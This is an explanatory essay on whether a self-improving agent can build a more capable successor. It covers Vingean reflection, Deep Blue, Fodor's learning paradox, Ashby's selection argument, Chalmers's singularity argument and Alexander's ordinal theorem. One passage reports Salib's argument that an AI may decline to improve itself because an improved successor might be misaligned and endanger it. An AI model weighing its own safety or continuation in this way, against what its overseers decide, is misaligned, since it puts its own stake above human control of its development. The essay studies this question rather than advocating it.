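# Can a self-improving agent build a successor more capable than itself?

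## The objection and three meanings of capability

A self-improving agent is a machine or program that can rewrite its own design or build a replacement for itself. The original agent is the parent, and the agent it builds or becomes is the successor. Interest in such agents comes largely from the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which a machine that is good at designing machines builds a better designer, which then builds a better one still. This requires an agent that can build a successor more capable than itself.

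In one sense, people already build things more capable than themselves. The engineers who design a pocket calculator, for example, cannot multiply as fast as it does. The objection concerns an agent that has to understand its successor well enough to vouch for it. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) finds an early version of this objection in the logician Kurt Gödel's remark that a creator must know every property of his creatures, since they have only the properties he gave them. If the parent agent knows every property of its successor, it is hard to see how the successor could be capable of anything new.

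### The objection in steps

Spelled out, the objection has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Before it builds a successor, the parent must judge that successor reliably.
2. To judge the successor reliably, the parent must know what the successor would conclude.
3. An agent that knows what the successor would conclude can already reach those conclusions itself.
4. So the successor adds nothing to what the parent had.

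Premise 1 needs some defence, because a parent could build a successor without checking the design first. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, urges caution because an improved AI might be misaligned, meaning its aims differ from its parent's, and would then endanger the parent. Salib argues that whether an AI seeks to improve itself depends on the order in which three abilities emerge: the ability to improve itself, to recognise this risk, and to align the improved version. The risk gives a parent a motive to check its design first, but only if the parent sees the risk and cares about it. Premise 1 therefore describes prudent parents and perhaps no others.

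Premise 3 is the most natural of the three. If the parent has already judged the successor reliable, and knows that the successor would declare a certain large number prime, then the parent can declare the number prime too. The parent needs the judgement of reliability because knowing what an unreliable source would claim is no reason to believe it.

Critics of the objection deny different steps. Premise 1 faces two difficulties. First, a machine can build offspring that prove more than it does if it doesn't have to prove them trustworthy first. Second, people have repeatedly built programs that outplayed them, after testing those programs without fully understanding them. Research on Vingean reflection, which is about judging a design without predicting its output, counts against premise 2, but it has run into difficulties with Löb's theorem on what a reasoner can prove about its own reliability.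 Other critics reply that a successor may compute or learn faster. They either deny premise 3 for any agent with limited time or deny that the conclusion follows from it. Experiments in which models train on their own output test the conclusion directly. In support of the objection, Alexander gives a formal version that does without premise 2 and assumes only that the parent knows the successor's code and knows that the successor is truthful.

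### Judging a player without knowing its moves

The name "Vingean" comes from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. He tried to write a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell rejected it, saying "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author would have to be as clever as such a character to work out what the character would think of. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, states the general claim that in any domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one.

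The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in May 1997. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well by making those moves. Its designers could not play that well, so they could not have predicted its moves. This reverses the reasoning of premise 3, and it casts doubt on premise 2 because the designers had good grounds for building the machine and entering it in a match without knowing what it would conclude.

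Deep Blue's programmers had reason to expect it to play well because they understood how it chose moves. It looked at its own possible moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies and so on, scored the position at the end of each line, and picked the move that led to the best score the opponent could not prevent. Somebody who understands this procedure can see, without working out any scores, that it selects for winning and that a deeper search will usually choose better. *Vingean reflection* says the programmers reached "a well-justified but abstract belief" that the machine was trying to win and was reasoning effectively to that end.

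A thought experiment in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* suggests that such a belief is more than a vague summary of beliefs about particular moves. An observer watches Deep Blue play and, before each of its turns, assigns a probability to every legal move. With twenty legal moves and no idea which is best, that might be 5 per cent each. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves by drawing from exactly those probabilities. In any given position the observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both players, yet the observer expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. The observer would also take an odd move from Deep Blue as a sign that it has found something good which the observer missed, but would think an odd move from RandomBlue was probably a blunder. The observer's beliefs about Deep Blue go beyond the move probabilities only because the observer lacks the computing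 power to trace every consequence of those probabilities through to the end of the game. This difference disappears in a game as small as noughts and crosses, where anyone can memorise the best play.

Vingean reflection is reasoning about the design of an agent, including one's own future self, whose exact outputs one cannot predict. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studied it in a technical report whose abstract appears in MIRI's *New report* (2015). They argued that a parent must reason abstractly about a smarter successor, because a parent that could predict the successor's actions in detail would already be as smart. In practice, the parent tries to prove that the successor will establish that any action is safe before taking it, without proving which action it will take. Fallenstein and Soares thought that the usual model of a rational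 agent, one that maximises expected utility, fails to respect this limit on prediction. They turned to agents that reason by formal proof, while granting that real agents are unlikely to rely on proofs for everything. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski has since sketched results for agents that do maximise expected utility. In programming-language research, Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes a practical version of the same idea, in which a system that modifies itself accepts only modifications that carry proofs, so that certain properties of the system hold however the modified code behaves.

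Everyday thinking also gives a reason to doubt premise 2. Yudkowsky points out that an agent deciding whether to think for another minute is in the same position as a parent judging a successor, since it cannot know in advance what it will think. Chess players can still have good reason to spend another minute on a move, because they know something about how their thinking tends to go. They could never have such a reason if a reliable judgement required knowing the conclusions beforehand.

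### The same move in three minutes and in eleven centuries

Deep Blue's designers seem to have built something better than themselves. A reader commenting on the Arbital entry on Vinge's Principle questions this, asking whether a person could carry out all of Deep Blue's computations on paper, one line at a time, and so predict every move.

The numbers are easy to work. IBM's *Deep Blue* gives the machine's speed as 200 million chess positions a second, and slides on its chess chip from Hot Chips, a conference on processor design, give the same figure as an average. A tournament move had an average allowance of three minutes, according to *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov*, an article from that year. Three minutes is 180 seconds, so one move covers

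200,000,000 × 180 = 36,000,000,000 = 3.6 × 10¹⁰ positions.

A person who checked one position every second, without sleep, would check about 3.16 × 10⁷ in a year and would need about 1,100 years to repeat the machine's work on a single move. The machine's ancestor Chiptest, a student project of 1985, checked 50,000 positions a second, or 9 million in three minutes. The same person could check that many in 104 days, which is far too long for a chess move but well within a human lifetime.

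Nothing in those eleven centuries requires an idea that the designers lacked. The slides state that the aim was to put every evaluation term from the chess books onto the chip, so much of the machine's chess judgement was already in print. The commenter concluded that Deep Blue may not be "more intelligent" than its makers, and that Vinge's Principle holds here only if there is a time limit. The second conclusion seems right. Whether the first is right depends on what "capable" means, and the word has at least three meanings in this debate.

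*Stored capacity* is everything an agent could eventually derive or do from what it holds now, given unlimited time and no new input. The formal literature tends to use this meaning. Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, counts an agent as knowing a fact if the agent would list it when ordered to spend eternity listing all the facts it knows. *Performance within a budget* is what an agent can do with a fixed amount of time, memory and data. Deep Blue's designers had the stored capacity to find its moves, given enough paper, but their performance within a budget of three minutes fell far short, since a person examining one position a second gets through only 180 in that time.

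*Rate of learning* is how fast an agent's performance rises per unit of experience or computation. It can diverge from performance. The same commenter observes that AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game go, trained on many more games than any human could play in a lifetime. It played superbly but had learned slowly per game. Standard definitions of superintelligence conflate learning with competence, according to a 2019 report from the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford. Discussions of self-improvement are prone to the same confusion.

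### What the objection proves under each meaning

If capability means stored capacity, the objection is nearly right, and premise 2 hardly matters. A parent that has the successor's complete code can run it by hand, however slowly, and reach any answer the successor would reach on its own. However, the parent needs some reason to trust those answers before it can be said to know them. The argument also covers only what the successor derives from its design, so it no longer applies once the successor receives data the parent never had.

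If capability means performance within a budget, the conclusion is false, and Deep Blue is the counterexample. Premise 3 fails, or at least the word "already" in it does. The designers could have reached the machine's conclusions, but about eleven centuries too late. Alan Turing (1950) identified this mistake in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, in answer to the view that machines can never surprise us. He blamed the assumption that a mind presented with a fact grasps all its consequences at once, to which he thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone. Anyone who believes this will naturally think that there is "no virtue in the mere working out of consequences". Turing granted that the assumption is often useful. Alexander builds it into his definition of knowledge, which he openly calls an idealisation, and he accepts that a successor might run so much faster than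 its parent that the parent could not feasibly simulate it.

The objection has a close parallel in information theory. Under a standard theorem, the data processing inequality, processing data cannot add information about its source. One might infer that a system gains nothing by training on data that it or another program has computed. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) gives AlphaZero as a counterexample, since this later DeepMind program learned from the rules alone, without human games. The paper's answer is to measure information relative to an observer with limited computing time. In Conway's Game of Life, for instance, a few simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off. An observer with unlimited computing power needs only the rules, but one who cannot run them far ahead also has to learn recurring patterns, such as shapes that travel across the grid. The computation has therefore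 given that observer something to learn, although the rules fixed all of it from the start.

The objection does not apply at all when capability means rate of learning, because its premises are about conclusions and a rate is not a conclusion. A parent may have good evidence that a new learning method needs half as many examples as its own, without knowing what the method will learn from examples that nobody has collected yet.

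A defender of the objection can answer that only stored capacity counts as intelligence and that the rest is just speed. That position is reasonable for some questions. For example, the mathematical truths that a line of machines could ever reach without outside help depend on stored capacity, so a successor that is only faster may be no advance. But speed matters in a chess match, where the result depends on what each player can work out in three minutes.

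### Some terms from logic

The theorems on both sides concern stored capacity and use a few terms from logic. A *formal theory* is a set of axioms and rules from which a machine can list all the theorems. For example, given only the axiom "0 is even" and the rule that if n is even, so is n + 2, a machine will print "0 is even", "2 is even", "4 is even" and so on without end. Alexander (2019) treats an idealised agent similarly. The agent knows whatever follows logically from other things it knows, and it is "mechanical" if a computer could list everything it knows.

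*Soundness* means that everything a theory proves is true. The little theory of even numbers is sound. Adding the axiom "7 is even" makes it unsound, because it then proves that 7, 9 and 11 are even. *Consistency* is the weaker property that a theory never proves a contradiction. The extended theory is still consistent, because it proves "7 is even" but never proves "7 is not even". Adding "7 is not even" as another axiom would make it inconsistent.

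*Proof strength* is how much a theory can prove, however long the proofs take. Two rules define addition: a + 0 = a, and a + (b + 1) = (a + b) + 1. These rules are enough to prove that 2 + 3 = 3 + 2, and likewise for any other particular pair of numbers, but not the general law that a + b = b + a for all numbers. Adding the principle of induction (if a statement holds for 0, and holds for n + 1 whenever it holds for n, then it holds for every number) makes the general law provable, so the enlarged theory is stronger. A faster computer that lists the same theorems as the old one is no stronger, so proof strength measures stored capacity but not performance within a budget.

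Soundness also gives the logician's version of what Deep Blue's designers did. We can be sure that every line the even-number machine will ever print is true without reading the lines, because the axiom is true and the rule never leads from a truth to a falsehood. Anybody could predict the billionth line of a theory this simple. For a rich theory of arithmetic, running the machine may be the only practical way to learn the billionth theorem, but an argument for soundness can have the same form. Anyone who has such an argument and the machine's program can also run the machine and believe whatever it prints. A parent can therefore approve a successor this way without foreseeing its conclusions, but all of those conclusions are then within the parent's own stored capacity.

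## Older arguments that learning cannot add power

The idea that nothing can get more out of itself than it already contains is much older than computers. Philosophers first applied it to learning, claiming that people can learn only what they could in some sense already know or think. If this is true of all learning, it also limits a machine that tries to improve itself by learning.

### Meno's paradox

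In Plato's dialogue *Meno*, Socrates and Meno try to define virtue and fail. Meno then asks how Socrates can search for something when he has no idea what it is, and how he would recognise it if he came across it. Socrates restates this as a dilemma in which people cannot search for what they know, since they already have it, or for what they do not know, since they do not know what to look for.

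Plato's answer is that learning is recollection. Socrates asks an enslaved boy who has never studied geometry how long the sides of a square must be to give it twice the area of a square with two-foot sides. The boy suggests four feet, which gives sixteen square feet instead of eight, and then three feet, which gives nine. Socrates draws the diagonal of the original square, and the boy agrees that a square built on it has the right area. Socrates says he only asked questions, so the boy must have had the knowledge in him already. On this account, learning is possible because it adds nothing to the capacity already stored in the learner.

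A simpler reply is that a person can know enough to recognise an answer without having it. The boy could see that four feet was wrong as soon as he worked out the area. Someone may search for a long time for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but can check 83 × 97 in a minute.

### Fodor's argument

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the modern version of the argument in *The Language of Thought* (1975) and also defended it at a debate between the psychologist Jean Piaget and the linguist Noam Chomsky. Piaget held that children pass through stages, each with a stronger logic than the last. Fodor thought that no process of learning could take them from one stage to the next. His paper is in the record of the debate, *Language and Learning*, edited by Piattelli-Palmarini, under the heading "On the Impossibility of Acquiring 'More Powerful' Structures".

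1. To learn a concept, a learner frames a hypothesis about what the concept applies to and tests it against experience.
2. To frame the hypothesis, the learner must already be able to express it in the language it thinks in.
3. A correct hypothesis states exactly what the concept applies to, so a learner who can express the hypothesis can already express the concept.
4. So nobody can learn a concept that they could not express before, or a language more expressive than the one they think in.

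Cognition and Culture's *Could preschoolers learn to reason deductively?* illustrates this with "grue", a word the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented. Something is grue if it is green before a certain date or blue after it. A learner who tests this definition must already have the concepts of green, blue and time. The word is new to the learner, but its meaning combines things the learner could already think.

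The argument is more striking when applied to logic. Suppose a child can join whole sentences with "and", "or" and "not" but has no concept of "all". To learn the word "all", the child would have to test a hypothesis such as "'all cups are red' is true if every cup is red", which already uses the concept. The child could describe three cups on a table by saying "this one is red and this one is red and that one is red", but no such list covers cups in general. According to lecture notes from the University of Warwick, Fodor concluded that people know at least one language without having learned it, and that this language is as powerful as any they could ever learn.

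He went further, holding that most simple words express concepts with no simpler parts. A learner could then build the hypothesis only from the concept itself, so such concepts would have to be innate. The extreme form of this view, that every concept with its own simple word is innate, is called Mad Dog Nativism.

Deigan (2021), in *Don't Trust Fodor's Guide in Monte Carlo*, calls the argument "Fodor's Circle" and connects it with the *Meno*. One could escape the circle by allowing that people can learn a concept they had all along, as some readers think Plato did. Deigan replies that this disputes only the wording of Fodor's conclusion, not its substance.

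### Carey's reply and the number seven

Susan Carey, a developmental psychologist at Harvard, rejects step 1. In Carey (2014) she claims to have met two of Fodor's challenges: showing how learning could increase expressive power, and defeating Mad Dog Nativism. She argues that people start with rich innate concepts, but that later systems of concepts can express things the early ones could not. A process she calls Quinean bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, helps people get from the early systems to the later ones.

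Her best-known example is counting. Infants have a rough sense of quantity, which lets them tell eight things from sixteen but not from nine, and they can keep track of up to three or four individual objects. Neither ability lets them represent exactly seven. Toddlers then memorise "one, two, three, four, five" as a string of sounds. They learn what "one" means, then "two" some months later, and then "three". At some point they notice that moving one word along the list goes with adding one object, and they extend the pattern to the rest of the list. Until then, the memorised words served as placeholders, with an order but no numerical meaning.

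It is hard to say whether this child has gained a concept or only some beliefs. In *Precis of the origin of concepts* (2011), Carey treats separating the two as a central task for psychologists, who must work out which aspects of a mental representation fix its meaning and which are only beliefs about what it represents. Her commentators also disagreed about the facts. According to her reply, *Concept Innateness, Concept Continuity, and Bootstrapping* (2011), some doubted that there are real breaks between early and later concepts, while others thought such breaks were much more common than she did.

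Fodor objected that the last step in this kind of proposal assumes what it is supposed to explain. To form the hypothesis that each number word stands for one more than the word before, a child must already be able to think "one more than". The philosopher Georges Rey develops this objection in *Innate and Learned* (2014) and adds Goodman's problem, that any finite set of examples fits endless hypotheses. A child who has seen the pattern hold up to "four" could conclude that it stops at "nine", so something in the child must already favour the right hypothesis.

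Rey's most useful point is the distinction between what a mind could express and what it can actually use. For example, the ideas of "some", "not" and "the same as" are enough to say that there are exactly seven cups: there is a cup, and another, and so on up to seven, no two of them are the same, and there is no further cup. In logical notation, saying that no two are the same takes seven variables and 21 clauses, one for each pair. If toddlers have these logical ideas, which is disputed, they could express "exactly seven" before they could count, but they could hardly use it to lay a table. Rey accepts that learning gives children new concepts to use, but denies that it extends what their minds could in principle express. Fodor had similarly allowed in 1975 that a short word for a complicated idea can relieve the memory.

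Shea (2011), in *Acquiring a new concept is not explicable-by-content*, suggests that Carey avoids Fodor's paradox by rejecting a tacit assumption about how psychology must explain the learning of new concepts. What a child already represents need not account for the new concept, and part of the change may lie in how the mental machinery is connected. The computer scientist Seymour Papert had made a related complaint at the debate with Piaget, saying in *Artificial Intelligence and General Development Mechanisms* that Chomsky found some grammatical structures unlearnable because his picture of learning was too simple. Papert also thought that research on powerful learning mechanisms could support the case for innate structure, by showing how much could grow from a few innate seeds.

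### What is left of Fodor's argument

Fodor was right that a learner that only chooses among hypotheses a fixed language can express will never end up with one outside that language. A program that fits straight lines to data can find any slope but will never find a curve. It also seems right that learning cannot start from nothing. Fodor's claim that all learning consists of choosing among such hypotheses is much weaker, because he supported it mainly by saying that nobody had described an alternative.

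Even where step 1 is true, the argument does not show that learning is useless. The line-fitting program could express every slope before it received any data, but it could not have worked out which slope was correct without that data. Fodor never denied this. His conclusion limits which thoughts a learner can have but leaves open how many of the true ones it comes to accept.

For machines, the limit on expression is also loose. Any general-purpose programming language can express every procedure that a computer can carry out. A parent that writes in such a language could therefore write the code of a far more capable successor, but it would have to find that code among all the programs it could write. The person looking for factors of 8,051 has a similar problem, since they can write down every candidate but do not know which to pick.

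Fodor distinguished learning a concept from acquiring it, and allowed that a person might acquire one without any hypothesis, for example through a blow to the head. This concession matters more for self-improvement than for child psychology, because a successor can gain concepts in a similar way. A parent agent may install a component without being able to say what the component will represent. But a parent whose own language really is poorer would have trouble vouching for the result, because it cannot state what the successor's new sentences mean and so cannot judge whether they are true.

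### Lovelace's claim and Turing's replies

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and that it "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". If she meant that a machine follows its program, she was right, and this is still true. But the objection to self-improvement also depends on the claim that whoever gives the orders knows what the results will be.

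Turing's point that nobody sees all the consequences of a fact at once answers that further claim. He reported in 1950 that machines often surprised him, usually because he had calculated carelessly or not at all, though he expected critics to credit the surprise to his own mind rather than to the machine. His reply does little against someone who cares only about stored capacity, since he could have worked out the same results with more patience.

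Turing's proposal for a machine that learns is a better answer. He suggested writing a program like a child's mind and then educating it, and he expected the teacher to know little about what went on inside. What such a machine does depends on its teaching as well as its original orders. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in February 1950 that a chess machine "might well defeat the program designer", though he added that the designer could easily get even by weakening its play. His text appears in Scientific American as *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning*.

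### Ashby on getting out more than the designer put in

The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby took up the question in a 1952 paper, "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?" Asaro's *Bibliography* (1999) also lists a talk on mechanical chess that Ashby gave at a conference in March 1952. In the talk, he excluded machines that win by sheer calculation. If the designer could look only three moves ahead, so could the machine. He asked whether it could still win by developing better judgement than the designer could give it.

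Ashby thought a game-playing machine could outplay its designer if it had a source of random variation and a way to select from what the source produced. The machine randomly alters how it plays and keeps the alterations that lead to wins, so nobody has to specify the resulting strategy. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification* points out that a designer who instead writes down every "good" move gets a machine no better than himself.

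In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) describes an objection to his own proposal, which is that a device can select only what its designer made it to select, and "it can do no more than he can". He compares this to a medieval engineer arguing that no machine can amplify a man's strength, because no machine gives out more work than goes in. But a stoker who shovels coal keeps a whole factory running without creating any energy. He uses a little energy to put the coal in the furnace, and the coal supplies the rest.

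Selection can work in two stages as well. Ashby imagines that he knows two plumbers, Brown and Green, and decides to telephone Green. Choosing one of two is a selection of one bit, the information in a single yes-or-no answer. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, which is a selection of 15.6 bits, since 2^15.6 is about 50,000. In the same way, a designer can select a goal from a few options and leave a machine to select the means from a vast number.

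Ashby had built a device, the homeostat, that worked on this principle. It had four connected boxes, each with a needle, and was at rest only when all four needles stayed near the centre. If a bystander changed the settings and the needles drifted away, the device kept switching to new internal settings, taken from a table of random numbers, until the needles were stable again. The table gave about 300,000 combinations, and Ashby did not know in advance which ones would work.

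Random variation is very easy to generate. Ashby calculates that the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air produce a given thirteen-symbol equation, in a suitable code, more than a hundred thousand times a second. They produce false equations just as readily, so the selector has to supply a test of success, a way to detect whether the test has been met, and a rule that keeps what passes and changes what fails. For chess, the test can be the result of a game, which anyone who knows the rules can judge. A designer can therefore set the test for a player much better than himself, just as the boy in the *Meno* could check an area he could not construct.

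However, the test has to be applied enough times. Ashby treats selection as receiving a message made up of "reject" and "accept" signals, which is most efficient when the two are equally likely. Singling out one of 300,000 combinations would then take at least 19 signals, each halving the field. Blind search takes far longer. A solution with a thousand components, each with a hundred possible values, has 100¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations. If the components can be settled one at a time, the search needs only 100,000 trials, or little more than a day at one trial a second. Ashby argued that many real problems can be at least partly divided this way. He thought chess was atypical, because moving one piece by one square can abruptly change the value of a position.

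Ashby also tried to measure how much of a machine's design comes from its designer. According to an index of his journal at ashby.info, fixing the behaviour of a machine with n states takes n log n bits. A machine with eight states needs a next state for each, and choosing one of eight takes three bits, so the whole design takes 24 bits. If the designer fixes the next state for two of the eight and the environment settles the other six, the designer has supplied 6 of the 24 bits. This fraction is meaningful, according to the index, only if no variety is lost on the way into the machine. The editor's introduction to Ashby's reprinted papers concludes more generally that the true designer is both the person who built the machine and the environment that sends it information.

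Random variation and selection are a good answer to the idea that a machine's design must come entirely from its maker. It is less clear that they add to stored capacity in chess. The rules fix the result of every game between two given programs, so a designer with unlimited time could go through all possible programs and find the best. Variation and selection find what the designer could have found, only sooner. But if the machine is tested in the world, and the environment determines which settings survive, the machine can come to contain facts that nobody could have derived from its original code, even with unlimited time.

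Another reply to Fodor appeals to chance. Deigan argues that step 2 confuses doing something with being able to do it. Somebody may open a safe by luckily guessing the combination, without having had the ability to open it. Likewise, a mind that generates hypotheses partly at random could by luck frame one that it had no prior ability to frame, and then keep it because it passes the tests. But if the symbols and the rules for combining them are fixed, random combination can produce only what that language can already express. Deigan's argument threatens only Fodor's inference from framing a thought to having had the concept all along.

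### Chalmers on creating greater intelligence

David Chalmers applied this kind of question to the intelligence explosion in *The Singularity* (2010). He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one far beyond that. He argues that there will be AI, that people will soon extend it to AI+, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++. He explicitly refuses to count extra speed alone as extra intelligence, so he cannot use the Deep Blue reply.

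Chalmers defines the question precisely in the formal version of his argument. Let G(x) measure some capacity of a system x, and let G′(x) be the highest value of G among the systems x can create. An agent can build a successor better than itself in this respect if G′(x) > G(x). His argument for an intelligence explosion also requires that increases in G lead to at least proportionate increases in G′. He calls this the proportionality thesis and regards it as the argument's most crucial assumption.

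The thesis could fail without making self-improvement impossible. Chalmers considers a line of machines in which a 10 per cent gain leads to a gain of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Each machine builds a better one, but the line never gets more than about 21 per cent above its starting point, because 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … approaches about 1.21. Chalmers thinks that gains will more likely grow. He points out that Turing was not so far above the average person in ability, yet he helped design the computer, while the average person designs nothing of importance. This is weak evidence for a general law, because Turing was one exceptional man who built on the work of many others.

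Chalmers supports the first step, from humans to AI+, by appealing to "extendible" methods, which people can easily improve to yield more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible, since parents cannot make cleverer children by getting better at reproducing. He thinks machine learning and artificial evolution are more promising, because people can improve the algorithm or run it for longer. He doubts that anyone will succeed by writing an AI directly. So the methods he relies on most require the least understanding of the result. He does not ask whether a creator could vouch for such a successor, and his argument does not challenge the objection's first two premises.

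### Is evolution a fair counterexample?

Chalmers also argues that evolution produced human-level intelligence without any intelligence or foresight, so people should be able to produce it too, and faster. He grants that evolution may have needed an enormously complex history or extraordinary luck. Luck is hard to rule out, because only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to consider the question. But even if the process was lucky and is unlikely to succeed again, on the standard scientific account it shows that a process without intelligence can produce intelligence.

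Evolution therefore refutes the general principle that a source must be at least as intelligent as what comes from it. Because evolution has no knowledge, it also refutes the claim, in Gödel's remark about creators, that whatever makes a creature must know all the creature's properties.

Evolution is not a fair counterexample to the objection about self-improving agents. That objection starts from a parent that judges its successor, and evolution does not judge in the required sense. Organisms either survive and reproduce or they do not. Evolution has no conclusions to share with its products, so premises 2 and 3 do not apply to it. Chalmers says in a note that evolution might count as an indirect case of less intelligent systems creating more intelligent ones, but he reserves the word "creation" for something more direct.

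The comparison is fairer if a reasoning agent uses evolution as a tool. Turing had this in mind in 1950, when he compared the initial program of his child machine to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He hoped the process would be faster than evolution because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change to correct it. Such an experimenter is an agent who judges the successor by how it performs.

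A parent could do the same, and would then avoid premise 2, because it can test a candidate without knowing in advance what the candidate will conclude. But this method shares a weakness with natural selection, which is that it keeps whatever passes, regardless of why it passes. Evolution favoured ancestors who left more descendants, yet it produced people who use contraception. The parent would know how its successor had done on the tests, but would need some further argument to trust it anywhere else.

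## A theorem that a parent outranks the successor it fully understands

Samuel Allen Alexander turned the objection into a theorem. If a parent knows its successor's code and knows that the successor is truthful, the parent ranks above the successor on a scale that uses ordinals to measure mathematical knowledge. Alexander published a formal proof in 2019 and a more accessible one in 2020.

### Counting past the finite numbers

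Ordinals extend counting past the finite numbers. The first ordinal greater than 0, 1, 2, 3 and all the rest is ω (omega), which is followed by ω+1, ω+2 and so on. The first ordinal above all of those is ω·2, and the first above ω, ω·2, ω·3 and so on is ω². For example, if we list all the even numbers in order, followed by all the odd numbers, then 1 is at position ω because infinitely many numbers come before it, and 3 is at position ω+1.

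A sequence of ordinals can increase forever, but a strictly decreasing one always ends after finitely many steps. No ordinal comes immediately before ω, so the first step down from ω has to jump to a finite number. If that number is a million, at most a million steps remain. The first step can land on any finite number, however large, so there is no limit on the length of the descent until that step is taken.

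### Programs that stand for ordinals

A computer cannot count up to ω, but it can store a program that stands for ω. Alexander wanted a notation that captures what is special about machines that build machines. "A program that prints programs" describes a machine that can write programs, but not one that can write program-writers. Adding another layer ("a program that prints programs that print programs") leaves the same gap one level up. So Alexander used a recursive definition, in which a program is a *notation* if everything it prints is also a notation.

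A program that prints nothing qualifies because it has no output that could fail the test, and this gives the circular-sounding definition a starting point. The other notations build up from there. Each notation stands for the smallest ordinal greater than all the ordinals its outputs stand for.

| Program | What it prints | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|
| End | nothing | 0 |
| Print('End') | End | 1 |
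| Print('Print('End')') | Print('End') | 2 |
| A loop that prints "End", wraps it in a print command, prints the result, and repeats this forever | the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on | ω |
| A program that prints the text of that loop | the loop | ω+1 |

Alexander counts a program as a notation only if everything it prints is already a notation. A program that prints "hello" does not qualify, because "hello" is not a notation. A program that prints its own text does not qualify either, because it would already have to be a notation in order to become one.

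No program can print all the notations and nothing else. Such a program would itself be a notation, so it would have to print itself, and the ordinal it stands for would have to be greater than itself. Any machine that prints only notations therefore misses some. Finding notations for large ordinals can take ingenuity. Alexander works through an example for ω² and leaves the much larger ε₀, the first ordinal above ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on, as an exercise.

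He then measures an agent by its *level*, the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal for which it knows a notation. Suppose an agent recognises the programs for all the finite numbers but has never thought of the loop. Its level is ω. If it comes to recognise the loop as a notation, its level rises to at least ω+1. A capable agent would also see that a program which prints a known notation is itself a notation. It would then recognise notations for ω+1, ω+2 and so on, so its level would be at least ω·2.

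### The theorem and its proof

According to the theorem, if a truthful parent knows the code of the successor it builds and knows that the successor is truthful, then the parent's level is higher than the successor's. The proof has five steps.

1. Imagine ordering the successor to spend eternity listing every program it knows to be a notation. The successor is a machine, so some program prints exactly that list.
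2. The parent can write such a program. It writes a general simulator, which takes any agent's code and prints what that agent would list if it received the order. It then pastes in the successor's code. Call the result P.
3. The parent knows that the successor is truthful, so it knows that everything P would print is a notation.
4. A program is a notation if everything it prints is a notation. The parent therefore knows that P is a notation.
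5. P stands for the smallest ordinal above everything on the successor's list, and that ordinal is the successor's level. The parent knows a notation for it, so the parent's own level must be higher.

For example, if the successor recognises notations for the finite numbers and nothing larger, its level is ω. P prints those notations, so it stands for ω. The parent recognises P, so the parent's level is at least ω+1.

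In this proof, the parent reasons about the whole list of conclusions at once and never predicts a particular one, so the argument does not need premise 2 of the original objection. The result is also stronger than the objection's conclusion that the successor adds nothing to what the parent could already derive, because here the parent can derive something that the successor never will.

If capability means stored capacity, the parent's advantage is real. It may still seem trivial, because it resembles a child's trick of answering any large number with "whatever you say, plus one". Unless the parent runs P, it may not know which notations the successor would come up with, or what clever methods it would use to find them.

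The proof also assumes little about what the agents know. In the 2019 version, the agents need to know only one fact about ordinals, the rule used in step 4. Alexander leaves addition and multiplication out of their language to show that the result does not depend on the self-referential sentences that Gödel built from arithmetic.

### Why an agent cannot outrank itself

The successor cannot reach its parent's level by applying the same method to itself, because it would have to know its own code and know that it is truthful. If it knew both, the theorem would apply to it as both parent and successor, and its level would have to be higher than its own level, which is impossible.

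The logician W. N. Reinhardt had already reached this conclusion by another route in 1985. He showed that an idealised machine able to reason about logic, arithmetic and its own knowledge cannot know both its own code and its own truthfulness, though it can know one of them. Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, constructs a truthful machine that knows its code but cannot know that it is truthful. The machine's axioms include the statement that program number n lists everything it knows. Each value of n gives a different machine, and a standard theorem about computation guarantees that the statement is correct for some n.

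Reinhardt also conjectured that a machine could know it was truthful and know that it had some code, as long as it did not know which one. Timothy Carlson proved this in 2000 using difficult results about the ordinals. *Fast-collapsing theories* (Alexander, 2013) gives an elementary proof of a weaker result.

This limits even the most cautious kind of reproduction, in which an agent copies itself. An agent that knows its own code can print an equally capable copy, but it cannot know that the copy is truthful, because it would then know that it is truthful itself. Löb's theorem creates a related difficulty for agents that trust only formal proofs.

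### No endless line of creations

Every descending sequence of ordinals ends, so the theorem implies that there cannot be an endless line of truthful machines in which each creates the next and knows both its code and that it is truthful. Alexander calls this corollary the Knight-Darwin Law for AGIs (artificial general intelligences), after a principle in biology named for Charles Darwin and Andrew Knight. Darwin held that no organism fertilises itself for endless generations. Even plants that normally fertilise themselves cross occasionally, for example when a storm damages the part that shields their pollen. Similarly, if a lone creator always knows the code of what it creates, then an endless line of machines in which each parent knows its child to be truthful must include some children with more than one creator.

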